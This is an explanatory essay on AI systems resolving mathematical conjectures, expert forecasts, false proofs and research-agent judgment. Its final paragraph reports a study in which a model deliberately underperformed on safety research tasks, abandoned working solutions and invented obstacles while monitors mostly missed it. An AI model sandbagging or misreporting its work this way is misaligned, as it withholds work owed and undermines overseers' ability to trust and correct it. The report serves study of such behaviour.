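The cycle double cover conjecture isn't a clear example of an avoided problem, because the combinatorialist Noga Alon told Scientific American that it had received considerable attention. Alon was surprised that the proof was short. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* takes less than three pages, and its main ingredient dates from the mid-1970s:

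1. It is enough to consider graphs with three edges at every point.
2. Label each edge with a string of three bits, not all zero, so that the three labels at every point cancel out. Two mathematicians had independently proved that this is always possible.
3. Replace each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label, so that at every point each string appears in either two of the three pairs or none.
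4. For each of the eight possible strings, the edges whose pairs contain it form separate cycles. Every edge has two strings in its pair, so the cycles cover it twice.

The third step is the difficult one, because the pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge have to match. OpenAI's model wrote this requirement as a system of linear equations and used a parity argument to show that the system always has a solution. Most of the tools had been available for about 50 years, so people's failure to find the proof was poor evidence that it needed new theory.

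The case doesn't show that the wording overcame a false belief in the model, because OpenAI changed several other things. The prompt allowed up to 64 agents to work at once, so a run of under an hour could have involved dozens of hours of agent work. It also kept most agents unaware of the favoured approach in the early rounds and assigned others to try to refute every candidate proof. OpenAI published no comparison run with the same agents and checks but without the instructions about the problem's status.

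Telling the model to assume a proof exists also gave it information, since it no longer had to split its effort between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. The same instruction would have misled a model working on the unit distance conjecture or the Jacobian conjecture, because both are false.

### Three accepted beliefs that were wrong

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie in a plane. In 1946 Paul Erdős used a square grid to get slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that, for large *n*, no arrangement could reach a fixed power of *n* above the first, such as n^1.01. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements that reach such a power. On the day of the announcement, Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the proven number of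 pairs to more than n^1.014.

Experts had believed the conjecture quite strongly. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Timothy Gowers recalls that he thought it unlikely to be false and never thought of trying to disprove it. He was more confident because a related problem about the number of different distances had turned out as Erdős expected. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into looking for a proof. Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

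A few people did look for a counterexample, but the most natural starting point looked unpromising. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The obvious generalisation replaces these with whole numbers from another fixed number system. Will Sawin explains that every such system gives essentially the same count as the grid, so there seemed to be no reason to try a sequence of them. OpenAI's model found a counterexample by using a sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had also briefly looked for a counterexample, had considered this approach but found it "very scary" because such constructions often fail.

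Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample a month earlier if it had spent as much time looking for one as it later spent studying the AI's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If Wood is right, the problem was fairly tractable for people who believed the conjecture might be false, and the usual forecast was low partly because hardly anyone was looking for a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that others used related techniques to solve more important problems within days of the discovery.

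OpenAI published no forecast by the model, but the model's reasoning gives some indication of what it expected. Arul Shankar noticed that most of it was attempts to build a counterexample. This could reflect good judgment about the conjecture, or a habit of trying constructions, which would waste effort on true conjectures. The evidence is also incomplete, because outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems but doesn't say how many, or how the model approached the others.

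The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture holds that another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

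$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes only basic calculus. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone had also checked it in Lean by the next morning. The two-dimensional case is still open.

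It is less clear how strongly experts believed this conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes conjectures in general as ideas mathematicians believe, and notes that Stephen Smale put this one on a 1998 list of 18 major problems. Neither fact shows how likely specialists thought it was to be true.

Later work by Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, does show how easy it is to underestimate what is possible. He wanted to know how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he starts with x + x²y + x³z as the third polynomial. It has x as a factor, and no polynomial in an invertible map can be factorised, so finding two other polynomials that make the determinant constant would give a counterexample. He then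 takes the simplest plausible form for those two polynomials and solves for their coefficients.

Van den Essen had first considered the even simpler x + x²y, but assumed that completing it was "too much to hope for". After finishing his example, he noticed that replacing y with y − xz turns its third polynomial into x + x²y. He misjudged which other counterexamples were possible even though he had seen Alpöge's.

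In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could have more than a thousand nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel. The three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients between them, so a blind search would have looked hopeless. His derivation is elementary, but he already knew that a counterexample existed, which made it worth pursuing one simple guess after another.

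The closest evidence of a model's judgment before the discovery is an answer Claude gave two days after it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that mathematicians were divided. The first claim was out of date, but because Claude didn't know the result, the second shows roughly what it would have said a week earlier. Claude did not report a strong consensus that the conjecture was true, and it gave no estimate of anyone's chance of resolving it.

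Researchers could recover other missing forecasts by asking models with old knowledge cutoffs and no web access. They would have to include problems that are still open, or the test would have the same bias as the date questions in CUSP.

The third belief concerned the Fourier transform, which separates a signal of *n* samples into its frequencies. The standard fast method, published in 1965, takes about n log n operations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-generated algorithm, published by OpenAI on October 6, 2026, that takes very slightly fewer. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the best possible count in the standard linear-circuit model is about n√(log n). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that this result has a Lean proof. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the number of operations would fall by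 a factor of four or five if both counts had the same constant factors, which they may not.

David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible for the related problem of multiplying integers. A theorem may have encouraged the same belief about the Fourier transform. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the transform needs about n log n operations if a circuit can multiply only by numbers of limited size. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover circuits that use larger numbers.

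In September 2026, experts believed n log n was probably optimal, and a model that said so would have reported their view accurately. No account of the discovery includes such a statement from a model, or a forecast of whether the model would beat the bound. The case therefore shows an error in the literature, but not whether a model shared it.

All three examples are here because the experts were wrong. AI systems also proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which most experts already believed. For a broader count, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined mathematics papers from March to August 2026 whose authors disclosed a substantial use of AI. The papers contained 717 records of named open problems:

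| Status according to the papers' authors | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, statement true | 329 | 46% |
| Resolved, statement false | 181 | 25% |
| Partly resolved | 93 | 13% |
| Still open | 103 | 14% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2% |

Of the 510 resolved statements, 35% were false. A prompt telling a model to assume each statement was true would have misled it on about a third of them. The share of false statements among all open problems could be lower, because a counterexample is often easier to find than a proof. An AI model assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions, without checking the mathematics. People rarely write papers about failed attempts, so the 71% that were resolved is not a success rate.

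### What persistence costs

Telling a model not to give up can produce false proofs as well as real ones. The cycle double cover prompt included an instruction to report, if the search failed, the strongest result the model could prove and the exact gap that remained, but a later instruction prohibited returning any partial result. A model that followed only the later instruction would have to keep working forever or present something as a complete proof.

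In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten problems from their unpublished work as a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* quoted one of them, Lauren Williams, as saying that "90 percent of the time" a model would produce a solution and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt looked at many of the circulating proofs and found them largely bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct. Models have improved a lot since then. Jin and colleagues cite a First Proof test in which AI systems produced acceptable solutions to seven of ten problems, but that score doesn't show how many false proofs the referees had to read.

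The best data on false proofs come from Google DeepMind's run on Erdős problems, where experts graded 200 answers and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed.

An invented example shows why checking matters so much. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard problems, correctly proves 30, and offers a false proof for 90% of the rest. Suppose a more insistent prompt doubles the number of correct proofs to 60, and that a checker never rejects a correct one:

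| Checking | Correct share with 30 real proofs | Correct share with 60 real proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% |
| Rejects 95% of false proofs | 41% | 59% |
| Rejects all false proofs | 100% | 100% |

Without a checker, the insistent prompt finds twice as many proofs, but a mathematician still has to read about 15 papers to find a correct one. A checker that catches 95% of the false proofs helps the reader far more. The prompt behind the cycle double cover result also demanded hostile checking, so this is another reason not to credit that result to encouragement alone.

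Lean can remove most of the false proofs, but it can't recover money spent on problems a model doesn't solve. Nearly all the money spent on GPT-6 Astra's attempts at FrontierMath Erdős went to such problems, and continued attempts didn't solve them within the budgets Epoch allowed.

Each extra solution also costs more as the spending limit rises. At the rate seen on OEIS Open, raising the limit from $20 to $200 costs up to $180 more per conjecture and solves one more conjecture in every ten, so each extra solution costs up to $1,800. If the trend continued, raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 would cost up to $18,000 per extra solution. A model that gave up at $200 might be making a sensible decision even if it could have solved the problem with more time.

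### How research agents choose and abandon ideas

A good researcher often has to abandon an approach to avoid giving up on the problem. *OpenFrontiers* found that models tend to give up early. The opposite failure is to keep working on the first idea because it looks promising.

Epoch AI found signs of that second failure when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

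General benchmarks appear to predict performance on this kind of work poorly. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The test covers one organisation's tasks and standards, so the gap could differ elsewhere.

A model may rely on its first attempt because it predicts that the idea will work, because it predicts that every alternative will be worse, or because it doesn't usually compare ideas. This behavior therefore doesn't show that the model rates the problem as easy. Asking it for a probability of success before each attempt, and again before it drops an approach, would help separate these explanations. The model's preference for its own work is clearer evidence of misjudgment, because Epoch could compare both pieces of work by the same standard.

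OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt addressed several of these weaknesses. If many agents converged on one idea, the agent in charge had to reassign some to neglected ideas. An approach that ended at a lemma as hard as the conjecture counted as blocked, and agents could return to it only with a new mechanism. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had made this mistake in its forecasts for Khaitan and colleagues by treating a reduction to an unproved step as most of a proof. The prompt's rules may therefore have mattered more than its eight-hour work requirement, but there was no comparison run to test this.

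The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture seems to have searched well without such detailed management. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose model with no special system for exploring proof strategies. Shankar writes in Alon and colleagues that it moved quickly through ideas from many areas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. But the published account covers one successful run, and it wouldn't show whether a model searching the same way had abandoned the right idea on a hundred other problems.

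Models may be worse at choosing questions than at searching for answers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg in July 2026 that people had tried to get machines to ask questions and the results were "abysmal", because the questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. He gave no numbers. A person also chose the Jacobian conjecture, since Alpöge thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for asking about it.

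A model's stated reason for abandoning an idea may not reflect what it believes about the problem's difficulty. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes staff seeing GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. If a research agent reports that a direction is hopeless, having another agent or a person attempt the same step can help show whether the first agent misjudged the problem.
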